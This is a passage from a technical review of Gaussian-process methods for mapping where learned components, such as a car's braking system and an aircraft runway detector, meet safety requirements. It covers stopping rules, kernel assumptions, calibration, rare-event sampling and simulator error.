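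The containment probability can be nearly right while the region has the wrong shape. With the first 20 runs, the probability had the 5% error, and the region was wrong over about 19% of the surface. An older method that Brunel and colleagues tested for comparison reached an error of 0.04% after 5,000 runs, but its region was still wrong over 6% of the surface. Testers with a slow simulator can't compute either error, since both require the true answer. They can repeatedly draw functions from the fitted process and see how far the region's edge moves, though this shows only the uncertainty represented in that process.

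### Rules for stopping

The crudest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, as Brunel and colleagues do. A slightly better rule, used in *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), is to stop when the last few estimates of the overall failure probability differ by no more than a chosen fraction. If the rule compares the last three estimates with a tolerance of 2%, then 0.0100, 0.0101 and 0.0102 would end the search. But an estimate also stays steady when the recent runs were uninformative.

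Other rules use the map's uncertainty. Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech and colleagues estimate a series of easier sets leading to the one they want. They stop work on each set when its expected relative error falls below a tolerance, which is stricter for the last set. Lämmle and colleagues average the probability of a wrong verdict over all candidate conditions and stop when it falls below a tolerance, preferably in several consecutive rounds. This limits only the average, so with an average of 0.01 on a grid of 10,000 conditions, about 100 verdicts are probably wrong.

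Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, shows how such a rule can go wrong. He estimated the failure probability of structures and test functions with Gaussian processes, and stopped when the expected number of wrong verdicts was at most 2% of the number of predicted failures in two consecutive rounds. In 198 analyses of problems with several separate failure regions, the fitted model had not properly learned at least one region, and it always underestimated the failure probability. Seventeen of these analyses met the stopping rule, with estimates between 0.38 and 0.89 of the reference value, and the other 181 used up their budget. A rule computed from the map can't count errors to which the map assigns almost no probability, and Yeh recommends separate checks that the runs cover the space.

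If the testers instead require a confident verdict for every candidate, they may never finish. If the true mean margin at some speed is exactly 1.645 m, so that f = p* = 0.95, the probability of a wrong verdict there stays near one half no matter how many runs they make.

Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, deal with this by adding a third verdict, "too close to call", for conditions whose true value lies within ε/2 of the threshold. Each candidate receives whichever of the three verdicts is most probable. Let r(x) be the probability that this verdict is wrong. The chance that at least one verdict is wrong can't exceed the sum of r(x) over all candidates, so they stop when

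1 − Σ r(x) ≥ δ,

with δ = 0.99 in their experiments. At that point all the verdicts are right together with probability at least δ. This is a simultaneous claim. It assumes a finite list of candidates and a fitted process that correctly describes what the testers know about the function.

For the nine braking speeds from 20 to 100 km/h, the sum after the first two runs is 1.40, and it has to fall to 0.01. Suppose ε is 1 m, so that "too close to call" covers mean margins within half a metre of the threshold. A speed exactly at the threshold would then need about 27 runs if its neighbours contributed nothing. Half a metre is a wide tolerance, covering satisfaction probabilities from 0.87 to 0.98, so the testers should treat "too close to call" as a refusal.

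Ishibashi and colleagues tested the new rule on three standard functions, with 400 candidates each, and on measurements of two silicon ingots, at 19,481 points each, to find the part too impure for solar cells. They scored each map by its F-score, which is high when the map finds most of the set and includes little else. Waiting until every candidate was classified with confidence usually exhausted the budget. A competing rule stops when the map gives a 95% probability that the F-score exceeds 0.95. It sometimes stopped while the score was still rising, and the true score was often below 0.95. The new rule stopped after the score had levelled off. It tends to stop late, which wastes some runs but is safer here than stopping early.

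A grid leaves the conditions between its points uncovered. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, drop the grid. One of their motivating examples is finding the image brightness or camera angles at which a trained model stays above a required accuracy. Their acquisition rule picks the condition with the highest value of

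score(x) = σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − t|),

where t is again the threshold. The floor ε keeps the rule from returning forever to conditions that lie almost exactly on the boundary.

A condition gets a verdict when its mean is at least β standard deviations from the threshold. Once the highest score is at most 1/β, every condition whose mean is more than ε from the threshold has a verdict. At the remaining conditions, the true values lie within 2ε of the threshold, with the stated confidence. Ngo and colleagues prove that the highest score falls to this level after enough runs, and that the number required grows with β²/ε² and with how much information the runs could still provide. On the braking map, with β = 1.96 and ε = 0.5 m, the highest score is 2.3, at 40 km/h, and has to fall to 0.51.

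They report better results than existing methods on several synthetic and real data sets. But their guarantee holds "for any point", meaning for each condition separately. With β = 1.96, each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, but the proof does not limit the chance that at least one verdict in the region is wrong. Testers who need that limit have to choose a larger β, as in the proof for the LSE algorithm, or compute a conservative estimate at the end.

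### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees start from a fitted process with the right kernel. The ten runs at 30 km/h show how much this matters. Nobody has tested 50 km/h, and what the map says about it depends on the length scale:

| Length scale (km/h) | Mean margin at 50 km/h (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Probability that f(50) ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.98 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 0.53 |
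| 40 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 2.84 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

With a length scale of 80 km/h, the testers would accept 50 km/h at 98% confidence with no run within 20 km/h of it. If the camera's detection range becomes too short at 45 km/h, that verdict is badly wrong, yet every stopping rule above would treat 50 km/h as nearly settled. The ten runs can't show which length scale is right, because they are all at one speed and every length scale fits them equally well.

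Real campaigns have more varied data, but the problem persists until there are enough runs. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains that with few runs, both short and long length scales are consistent with the results, so the likelihood has no sharp peak. If the true length scale is shorter than the fitted one, the intervals widen too slowly away from the runs and miss much of the true function.

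Capone and colleagues address this by finding a range that contains the true length scale with high probability, given the runs. They then compute the standard deviation from the shortest length scale in the range and multiply it by a factor large enough to cover every other value. For the original two braking runs and a range of 10 to 40 km/h, the general formula raises the multiplier from 1.96 to more than 18, which would make the map useless. They note that smaller factors are often enough, particularly for the squared exponential kernel or when the fitted means hardly change across the range.

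Physical knowledge may help more. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proposes using known limits on the function's size and slope to restrict the kernel's parameters. An engineer can estimate from braking physics how much the mean margin could fall per km/h, then rule out length scales that make such a fall implausible.

Even with the right length scale, a guarantee needs an assumption about the function. Some proofs assume that the function is a random draw from the process. Others assume a bound on its norm, a number that grows as the function varies more sharply than the kernel implies. The width of the intervals depends on this bound, so setting it too low makes them all too narrow. In practice nobody knows the bound, and the runs can't provide an upper limit because the function may vary sharply between them.

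Lämmle and colleagues work out a bound of the first kind that holds at all conditions at once. It requires a limit on how steeply the function can change, and it was very conservative in their example. The ordinary Gaussian process intervals were reliable in most of their cases, so they may well be adequate in practice. But that evidence comes from their test problems, and a safety case would need evidence from the component at hand.

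### Checking the map against its own uncertainty

Quindlen and colleagues wanted a check that costs no extra runs. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its mean. Here it gives

P(|f(x) − p(x)| ≥ a) ≤ Var[f(x)] / a²,

where p(x) is the map's estimate and a is the size of the error. The variance has no simple formula in their method, so they approximate it by

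exp(−μ²/ε²) Σ / (2πε²),

where ε is the noise standard deviation again. They warn against blindly putting this approximation into the inequality, and the braking map shows why. At 30 km/h, with two runs, numerical integration gives a variance of 0.0060. The chance of an error of 0.1 or more is then at most 0.60, which is true but not much use. The approximation gives 0.0005, about a twelfth of the correct value, and turns the limit into 0.05. According to the map's own distribution, the chance is about 0.08. The supposed upper limit is therefore false, and it errs on the unsafe side.

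Testers can still use the approximate variance to rank which predictions to trust least. In their first case study, Quindlen and colleagues removed the 5% of conditions with the highest approximate variance, and the average error over the rest fell by 12 to 22%. Removing 10% lowered it by 40%. In the drone study, removing 5% lowered the error by up to 12–16%, and removing 10% lowered it by at least 28%.

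But a length scale that is too long makes the variance too small everywhere, and the testers can't detect that from the ranking. To do so, they need results that they didn't use to build the map.

### Checking the map against other runs

The most direct check is to hold some runs back from the fit, or make new ones, and compare their results with the map's predictions. Quindlen and colleagues call this wasteful because each held-out run could have improved the map. Some waste seems acceptable when the map will be used to justify operating a vehicle. Another check is to leave out one run at a time, refit the map and predict the missing result. This needs no extra simulation, but it mostly tests the map in the areas where the acquisition rule concentrated the runs.

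The testers subtract the predicted mean from each held-out margin and divide the result by √(Σ + ε²). If the map is right, about 95% of these values lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Out of 40 values, two outside that range would be normal, but eight would mean the intervals are too narrow.

With pass/fail results, the testers can check whether the map is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.9 happen about 90% of the time. They group the held-out runs by predicted probability and count the passes in each group. Suppose 100 runs have predictions of about 0.97. About 97 should pass, give or take two or three. If only 90 pass, the map is overconfident.

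Near a high threshold this check is weak. If the map predicts 0.99 where the true value is 0.97, 100 runs will show at most one failure about 20% of the time. Grouping can also hide errors, since an estimate that is too high at dusk may cancel one that is too low at noon, so it makes sense to also count passes separately by speed and by light level.

The testers should also refit the map with other kernels, such as a Matérn in place of the squared exponential, and with a shorter length scale on each axis. Refitting takes seconds or minutes and needs no new simulation. If a condition is acceptable under only one kernel, that result depends more on the kernel than on the runs. A cautious team accepts only the conditions that are acceptable under every plausible fit, and does the next runs where the fits disagree.

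### Fresh runs from the accepted region

You can learn almost nothing about the component from a campaign's overall pass rate, because the acquisition rule determined where the runs went. A rule that concentrates runs near the 0.95 boundary will produce a pass rate fairly close to 95%. The CDF-variance rule of Quindlen and colleagues places more runs in conditions where the car stops about half the time, so it will produce a much lower pass rate for the same car. The fitted map accounts for where the runs were because it relates each result to the condition in which it occurred.

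A meaningful pass rate must come from fresh runs. The testers first fix the accepted region, then draw conditions from it at random. For each run, they also redraw the variation that the map averages over. They keep the results out of the map until the test is over. By the zero-failure formula, 299 runs without a failure support a pass rate of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. This result doesn't depend on a kernel, a length scale or a smoothness assumption, as the map does, so it is a valuable check on the map.

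However, the claim covers only the region's average pass rate, which can hide weak conditions and, like the overall pass rate, depends on how the testers sample conditions. If the car fails half the time in 1% of the region and never fails elsewhere, the average is 0.995, and all 299 runs will pass in about 22% of such tests.

Better statistics can't turn these runs into a claim about each condition because, as Lämmle and colleagues note, guarantees for each individual input are impossible without further assumptions about the distribution. The testers can either repeat runs at one condition until those runs alone show how often the component meets its contract there, or rely on the kernel to connect neighbouring conditions.

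The 299 runs also have to be a single attempt. If one fails and the testers start again, an inadequate component gets another chance to pass. A component with a true average just below 0.99 has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. A team that wants a second attempt should say so beforehand and divide the permitted error between the two, which raises the requirement to 368 straight passes in either one.

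## What makes a map wrong

A map can predict held-out runs well and still be wrong about conditions that no run has covered. It can also describe the simulator correctly and be wrong about the real car. Some of these errors show up in the results, but testers can find others only by making a different kind of run.

### Missed pockets

Suppose the component always fails in a pocket of conditions that fills a fraction v of the mapped domain. If the testers spread n runs uniformly at random over the domain, the chance that they all miss the pocket is (1 − v)ⁿ. With 1,000 runs and a pocket that fills 0.1% of the domain, that chance is 37%. If the component fails only half the time inside the pocket, the chance of seeing no failure there rises to 61%.

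An even grid does better when the pocket is compact. On a map with two axes, a square pocket of this size covers about 3.2% of each axis, or 2.5 km/h of the braking car's speed range. A 32-by-32 grid of conditions always puts at least one run in it. But a pocket of the same area that is 1% wide and 10% long can fit between two rows of the grid.

Pockets like this can come from combinations of conditions, such as a slippery road and a noisy sensor. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, points out that validation usually counts total simulated kilometres rather than how many high-risk combinations the simulator has covered.

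An acquisition rule can do worse than uniform runs because it keeps refining the boundary it has already found. Ngo and colleagues saw this in their 2024 experiments on two artificial functions, where the target set consisted of small separate regions that together filled about 8% of the space. In some repetitions the competing rules, including the straddle, got stuck at one region's boundary and failed to find others. The floor ε in Ngo and colleagues' own rule controls this behaviour. After 20 runs on the two-axis function, a small floor had kept the runs close to the boundary, and a floor of 0.5 had scattered them far from it. With a floor of 0.1, the rule had found one region and placed runs near two more.

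Their rule gained less where the set was a single connected region, as in a four-axis map of a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The axes described how far each image was scaled, rotated and sheared. Testers don't know in advance whether their component's failures form one region or several.

How the software searches for the highest score also matters. It can climb towards a maximum from several starting points, or score a large random pool of candidates and take the best one. On three problems with several failure regions, Yeh found that climbing left at least one region unlearned in 59 of 60 analyses, more often than the pool did. He recommends the pool as the default, but 13 of his 17 analyses that stopped early with too low a failure estimate had used pools.

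The evenly spread runs recommended earlier are meant to catch such pockets, and the next section describes an experiment on what happens without them. Testers can also calculate the smallest pocket those runs would probably hit. A set of m runs spread at random has at least a 95% chance of hitting any given pocket that fills about 3/m of the domain or more. If 200 of 1,000 runs are exploratory, that minimum is 1.5% of the domain. It would be useful to publish the minimum with the map, since finding a pocket of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 exploratory runs.

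*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that an earlier sampling method can miss isolated failure regions if its starting runs are not diverse. It proposes a method that samples the whole domain densely. With enough runs, this method will find every failure region, but with a few hundred it can still miss a small one.

The only visible sign of a pocket of failures is a failure where the map predicted almost none. A smooth map barely changes after one such failure among many passes. Before attributing the failure to chance, testers should repeat the condition with fresh random draws and make several runs at nearby conditions.

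### Sharp jumps

A detector can lose its target completely below a certain light level, and a controller can switch modes above a certain speed. If the change always happens at the same light level or speed, averaging over runs doesn't smooth it out, so the satisfaction function jumps there too.

Suppose the braking car's mean stopping margin is 5 m at speeds up to 45 km/h, and a change of controller mode cuts it to zero above that. The testers measure margins of +5 m at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, and 0 m at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. With the same prior, length scale and noise as before, the Gaussian process fits a gentle slope across the jump. At 47 km/h it predicts a mean margin of 2.04 m with a standard deviation of 0.62 m. Because the required mean is 1.645 m, the map gives a 74% probability that this speed is acceptable, although the car stops in time in only half of its approaches there.

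The same map puts the boundary at about 49 km/h, which is 4 km/h too high. The measured margin is 1.6 m above the fitted curve at 40 km/h and 1.5 m below it at 50 km/h. Large errors of opposite sign at neighbouring conditions, like these, suggest a jump, as does a fitted length scale that keeps shrinking as runs are added.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point to a more basic difficulty with discontinuous outputs. An output that jumps from 5 to 0 never equals the threshold of 1.645, so there is no level set to find even though there is a boundary. Instead of modeling the output, they classify each run only by which side of the threshold it fell on.

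Their method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labelled groups of points. It produces a decision function s(x), which is positive on one side of the estimated boundary, negative on the other and zero on it. Only the runs closest to the boundary affect s(x), which makes it quick to compute. To choose the next runs, the method gives every condition an energy

U(x) = c s(x)² / 2,

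where c is a constant. The energy is zero on the estimated boundary and rises on both sides, like a valley with the boundary as its floor.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then generates candidates by simulating a ball that rolls through this valley without friction. The slopes push the ball back towards the floor, but nothing slows it along the floor, so it travels far along the boundary. In the timing test, ten such simulations produced 2,000 candidates. The method picks a small batch of candidates that lie far from each other and from earlier runs, simulates them, and retrains the classifier. Generating the candidates took about a minute in total over a campaign of 200 runs.

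Betti and colleagues compared this with two Gaussian process rules, the straddle and the largest variance, on three simulators with abrupt changes. They scored each map by its F-score, for which 1 is perfect:

| Simulator | Parameters | Total runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling between two hollows | 3 | 250 | The straddle never reached 0.97; the classifiers did |
| Genetic switch in bacteria | 4 | 250 | The Gaussian process rules never reached 0.95; only the new method reached 0.99 in a notable share of repetitions |
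| Water released by a dam break | 4 | 200 | The Gaussian process rules stayed inaccurate; the new method needed the fewest runs |

The Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel that was tuned after every batch, so the comparison was fair. On the rolling-ball problem, it was competitive in the early stages. Other classifier rules that spread out their runs did about as well as the new method on that problem, so most of the gain there came from classifying instead of modelling the output. The sampling method made a clearer difference with four parameters.

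The method assumes that repeating a run gives the same result, but a learned component can meet its contract on one run and miss it on the next under the same operating condition. Deciding whether its satisfaction probability at one condition is above 0.95 can therefore take 59 runs. Exploration is also still needed, because the method refines a boundary that the initial runs have already found, and Betti and colleagues say it isn't obvious why it would discover a separate one.

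Testers can locate where the controller switches modes if the simulator reports the current mode and that mode depends only on the operating parameters. They can then fit a separate Gaussian process on each side of the switch, so that good results in one mode don't raise the estimates for the other. If the controller's code specifies the switching speed, they can divide the map at that speed without searching for it.

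### Many parameters

Ten levels on each of six axes give a million combinations. Testing each one separately with 59 runs would take 59 million runs. A Gaussian process needs far fewer, but with many axes, most conditions are far from every run, so the variance stays high almost everywhere. The straddle scores then become nearly equal, and the straddle rule does little better than choosing conditions at random.

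Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, deal with this by working in small boxes called trust regions. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of boxes, usually 50, and fits a separate Gaussian process inside each. In every round it moves each box to the point where the fitted mean is closest to the threshold, then checks whether the threshold lies well within the range of values the box might contain. If it does, the box can nearly double in volume; otherwise the box shrinks, and the algorithm discards it once its volume falls below half the starting volume.

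The algorithm uses a Gaussian process fitted to all the runs to place a replacement at the point outside the boxes with the highest straddle score. It also makes a run at the point with the highest straddle score inside any box. Each box is longer along the axes with long length scales.

The tests covered problems with 2 to 1,000 parameters. The main comparison used eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters and tested the method against random choice, the plain straddle and an earlier method based on a Bayesian neural network. The method had the best F-score averaged over the whole campaign on six of the eight problems. It had the best final score on five and tied with the neural network method on a sixth. The plain straddle did best on a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters, where only 3.3% of the space belonged to the set.

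The final F-score was 0.87 on a car side-impact problem with 74 parameters and 0.84 on an artificial function with 200. It was only 0.42 on one function with 1,000 parameters, where a map that accepted every condition would have scored 0.33 because a fifth of the space belonged to the set. The method also takes more computing than the straddle (992 minutes compared with 19 on the 200-parameter problem), although the difference hardly matters when each simulation is slow.

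Ngo and colleagues prove that the verdicts outside the boxes become more accurate as the algorithm creates new boxes. The proof treats each condition separately and does not cover the inside of the boxes, which they consider too small a part of the space to matter. The inside matters for a safety map because the boxes lie on the boundary, so testers should check the conditions there with new runs.

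Few driving maps need hundreds of axes, and removing some of the six is often better than using a method built for a thousand. With ten values per axis, reducing six axes to three cuts the grid from a million combinations to a thousand. A simple screening test starts from a random condition, changes one parameter at a time and records the change in the margin. With six parameters and 20 starting conditions, this takes 140 runs. The testers should use the same random draws before and after each change, so that the difference is due to the parameter rather than chance.

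A parameter that matters only in certain conditions can look unimportant in such a test. For example, the sun's angle may have no effect under cloud but a large one under a clear sky. If one starting condition in ten has a clear sky, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 starting conditions tested will have one. A large effect at one starting condition is therefore stronger evidence for keeping an axis than a small average effect is for dropping it. Betti and colleagues similarly point out that when a method searches for a few important combinations of parameters, nobody knows beforehand how much data it will need to find them.

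The testers can either average the results over a dropped parameter or fix that parameter at one value, in which case the map covers only that value.

### Thresholds near one

The closer the threshold is to one, the less information each pass/fail run provides. With the logistic function, the latent value g is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and one run provides p(1 − p) units of statistical information about g. After n runs at one condition, the standard error of g is roughly 1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

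| Satisfaction probability | Information per run | Compared with a run at 0.5 | Straight passes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5 times less | 59 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 times less | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 250 times less | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 2,500 times less | 29,956 |

At one minute per run, the last test would take almost 21 days for a single condition. A component that fails once in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail that test about 26% of the time.

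A map shows this shortage of evidence less plainly than a count of runs does. If every satisfaction probability was equally likely beforehand, then after 299 straight passes at one condition there is a 95% probability that the true value is at least 0.99, but only a 3% probability that it is at least 0.9999. If a map shows 0.9999 after a few hundred pass/fail runs, most of that estimate comes from the prior and the kernel, and refitting with a different prior will show how much.

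Margins carry more information than pass/fail results, but estimates based on them depend heavily on the shape of the margin distribution. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 1 m, a satisfaction probability of 0.9999 requires a mean margin of 3.72 m. Suppose the noise instead follows a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, which produces extreme values more often. At the same mean margin, the car then fails in 0.24% of runs instead of 0.01%, or 24 times as often. Thirty measured margins are often too few to distinguish the two distributions.

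Testers can fit a curve to only the smallest margins and extend it to zero. This assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses, which isn't true if most close stops come from weak braking and most collisions from late detection. *Simulating the Unseen* similarly warns that surrogate safety measures, which record how close traffic came to a crash, are trustworthy only near zero, and that moderately low values are little help in estimating how likely a crash is.

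Rare-event sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for this. In importance sampling, the testers draw the averaged-out variation w from a distribution q(w) that makes difficult cases more likely than they are under the real distribution p(w). Each failure is weighted by p(w)/q(w), and the estimated failure probability is the sum of those weights divided by the number of all runs.

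Suppose the car fails in 1% of its approaches to dark trailers and never fails otherwise. If dark trailers are 1% of the obstacles, the overall failure probability is 0.0001, and 10,000 ordinary runs would contain one failure on average. If the testers put a dark trailer in half of the runs, they can expect 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001, but its relative error is about 14% instead of 100%.

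The testers had to know about the trailers to do this. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that for the estimate to be correct, q must be able to produce every kind of failure. In practice, it must also produce each kind often enough. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this on a problem with three failure regions. A method whose sampling distribution rarely produced extreme values missed the third region, which clearly biased its estimate. The paper fixes this by using a distribution with heavier tails, which samples distant regions more often.

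*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes another approach, subset simulation, which expresses the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. For example, one run in ten might leave a gap of less than 3 metres, one in ten of those less than 2 metres, one in ten of those less than 1 metre, and one in ten of those might end in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, but each step needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of about 0.1. The method needs a margin that measures how close each run came to a collision, and it works poorly if collisions don't develop from near misses.

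Learned search methods can find failures that nobody anticipated. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none. That is strong evidence that such failures exist, but without the right weights, testers can't use the results to tell how often they happen.

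These methods can also use the map. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) first uses runs to locate the failure boundary with a Gaussian process, until further runs add little information, and then uses the remaining runs for importance sampling. Computing the failure probability from the fitted process alone would need no more runs, but any error in the process would carry over into the estimate. In a mapping campaign, testers would do this at only a few conditions near the boundary, because each condition needs its own estimate.

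### Simulator error

If the simulator is wrong, more simulated runs reduce the map's estimated uncertainty while leaving the boundary in the wrong place, and nothing in the simulated results can reveal the error.

Suppose the simulated mean margin falls by 0.125 m for every extra km/h and reaches the required 1.645 m at 40 km/h. If the simulator's tyres grip too well and every real margin is 1 metre shorter, the real boundary is at 32 km/h. At 40 km/h the real mean margin is 0.645 m, so the car stops in about 74% of approaches instead of 95%. In general,

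shift of the boundary ≈ error in the margin / slope of the margin.

The same error moves the boundary further where the margin changes slowly with speed. If the margin fell by only 0.05 m per km/h, an error of 1 m would move the boundary by 20 km/h.

Real tests are expensive, so it makes sense to run them near the simulated boundary, where an error would change a verdict. Testers should record the margins there. If real margins have a standard deviation of 1 m, the average of 16 track tests at 40 km/h has a standard error of 0.25 m. If the error is the same at nearby speeds, this locates the boundary to within about 4 km/h either way, at 95% confidence.

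To correct the rest of the map, testers can combine the two kinds of data in one model. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) uses the standard form, which Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001. Applied to the car, it is

real margin(x) = ρ × simulated margin(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a second Gaussian process that describes the remaining difference. Many simulated runs determine the general shape of the curve, and a few real ones determine ρ and δ. In an illustration in *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025), such a model predicted the mean better and had a lower variance than one fitted to the costly data alone.

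*Data-Driven Structural State Estimation via Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Models* (2025) combines simulations with physical experiments in this way. It uses a single ρ everywhere, although the true relation can vary from place to place, and still reports better predictions than an ordinary Gaussian process. But *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) notes that low-fidelity data reduce uncertainty about high-fidelity results only if the two are sufficiently correlated. If the simulated camera never misses a vehicle at dusk and the real one often does, simulated runs at dusk won't help.

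The correction also fades with distance from the real tests. Suppose ρ = 1 and δ has a prior mean of zero, a standard deviation of 1 m and a length scale of 20 km/h. If the margin in the 16 track tests at 40 km/h averages 1 m less than in the simulation, the model lowers its estimate there by 0.94 m, with a standard deviation of 0.24 m. At 60 km/h it lowers the estimate by only 0.57 m, with a standard deviation of 0.81 m. Farther away, the estimate returns to the simulator's value, even though no real tests have checked the simulator there. If tyre grip causes the error, it will probably persist at other speeds, so the testers should include a shift in the prior mean of δ or test at a second speed.

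*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) combines simulators of different accuracy to find failures of learned controllers. It fits Gaussian processes to margins and runs every condition from the more accurate simulator in the less accurate ones too. Doing the same for a track test means recording the speed, light and road surface, then simulating the same approach to the same target. If the track uses one grey dummy car and the simulator draws vehicles of every type and colour, the measured difference will include the effect of the dummy as well as simulator error.

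## What mapping has found in landing and driving systems

A camera-based landing system has to find the runway before it can steer towards it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) maps where a prototype runway detector fails. The team came from Stanford University and Xwing, a company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft and funded the work.

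### The runway detector

The detector is a convolutional neural network that marks the runway's corners and outline in pictures from a forward-facing camera. The aircraft can use these marks to estimate its position as it lands. Moss and colleagues generated the pictures in X-Plane, a flight simulator, and counted a run as a failure if the detector missed the runway. The contract assumes that the aircraft is on its final approach, because the detector is active only then.

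The map's two axes are the glide slope angle (how steeply the aircraft descends), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles (about 0.2 to 7.4 km). At one nautical mile, an aircraft is about 97 metres up on a 3-degree slope and about 227 metres up on a 7-degree slope. Some of these approaches could be dangerous to fly, but a simulator can include them safely.

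Moss and colleagues also assumed how often each condition occurs. They gave the glide slope a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of approaches lie between 2 and 4 degrees. For distance, they used half of a normal distribution that peaks at the runway, which puts 68% of the probability within one nautical mile. They note that flight records could supply more accurate distributions.

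The Gaussian process fit is simpler than the pass/fail methods described earlier. It turns each pass into a fixed negative number on the logit scale and each fail into a fixed positive one, then applies the exact formulas for measured values. The formulas contain no noise term, so the map matches every result exactly. The kernel is the roughest commonly used Matérn, with a length scale fixed in advance.

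### Three runs per round

Let F(x) be the map's estimated probability of failure at condition x, which is one minus the satisfaction probability. Let σ(x) be the map's standard deviation and π(x) the assumed likelihood of the condition in service. In every round, three acquisition rules each choose one run.

The first rule explores. It picks the condition with the highest value of

σ(x) π(x)^(1/αt),

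where t is the number of the round and α is a setting. This is the largest-variance rule with a preference for common conditions, and the exponent makes that preference fade. At equal distance, a 5-degree approach is only 0.0003 times as likely as a 3-degree one. With α = 1, the 5-degree approach therefore gets 0.0003 times the weight in the first round, but 0.45 times in the tenth and 0.92 times in the hundredth.

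The second rule refines the boundary. It picks the highest value of

[F(x)(1 − F(x)) + 0.1 σ(x)] π(x)^(1/αt).

The product F(1 − F) is largest when F is 0.5, so the rule favours conditions that the map can't classify as a pass or a fail.

The third rule samples likely failures. It takes all the conditions where F(x) + 0.1 σ(x) is at least 0.5 and draws one with probability proportional to π(x). This concentrates runs on the predicted failures that the aircraft would meet most often.

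The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs (57.2%) over 333 rounds. This rate reflects the search for failures and does not estimate how often the detector fails in service. The failures formed several separate regions of the map.

### Weighting the map by how often conditions occur

To estimate the failure rate in service, Moss and colleagues weight the map by the likelihood of each condition:

P(failure) ≈ Σ π(x) G(x) / Σ π(x),

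where G(x) is 1 if F(x) is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For a map with two axes, the sums cover a grid of 500 by 500 conditions. This takes little computing because it uses the fitted map and needs no new simulation.

The runway detector's estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one in 172. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. If the testers had instead drawn all 999 runs from the assumed distribution, they would have expected about six failures and a relative standard error of about 41%. Reducing that error to 10% would take roughly 17,000 runs.

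The braking car shows what the weighting adds to a map. Suppose it fails in 1% of approaches at 30 km/h, 5% at 50 km/h and 40% at 70 km/h (invented numbers again). The weighted failure rate depends on where people drive:

| Speed (km/h) | Failure rate | Share of approaches in town | Failures in town | Share on a fast road | Failures on a fast road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 70% | 0.7% | 50% | 0.5% |
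| 50 | 5% | 28% | 1.4% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 70 | 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 20% | 8.0% |
| All speeds | | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 10.0% |

Almost half of the failures in town happen at 50 km/h, so improving the car at that speed would prevent the most collisions there. Moss and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the most likely failures first. But a low weighted failure rate in town doesn't make the car's performance at 70 km/h acceptable.

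*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) separates the task of locating the boundary from that of estimating how often a vehicle will violate a requirement, given how likely each scenario is. For the second task, it cites a comparison of six kinds of model, in which the best was a simple one that averages known results and gives nearby ones more weight.

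### Tests with a known answer

Moss and colleagues did not know the detector's true failure boundary, so they couldn't measure the map's error and instead tested the method on three artificial functions. They built the first to resemble the failure region they had observed for the detector. The second has two separate square failure regions, and the third has three rounded ones.

For comparison, they fitted the same Gaussian process to evenly spread or random runs and applied the same weighting. The differences in the table therefore come only from the choice of runs. It shows the relative error in the failure probability after about 1,000 runs:

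| Test function | Three rules | Random | Quasi-random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the detector | 0.7% | 26% | 51% | 58% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

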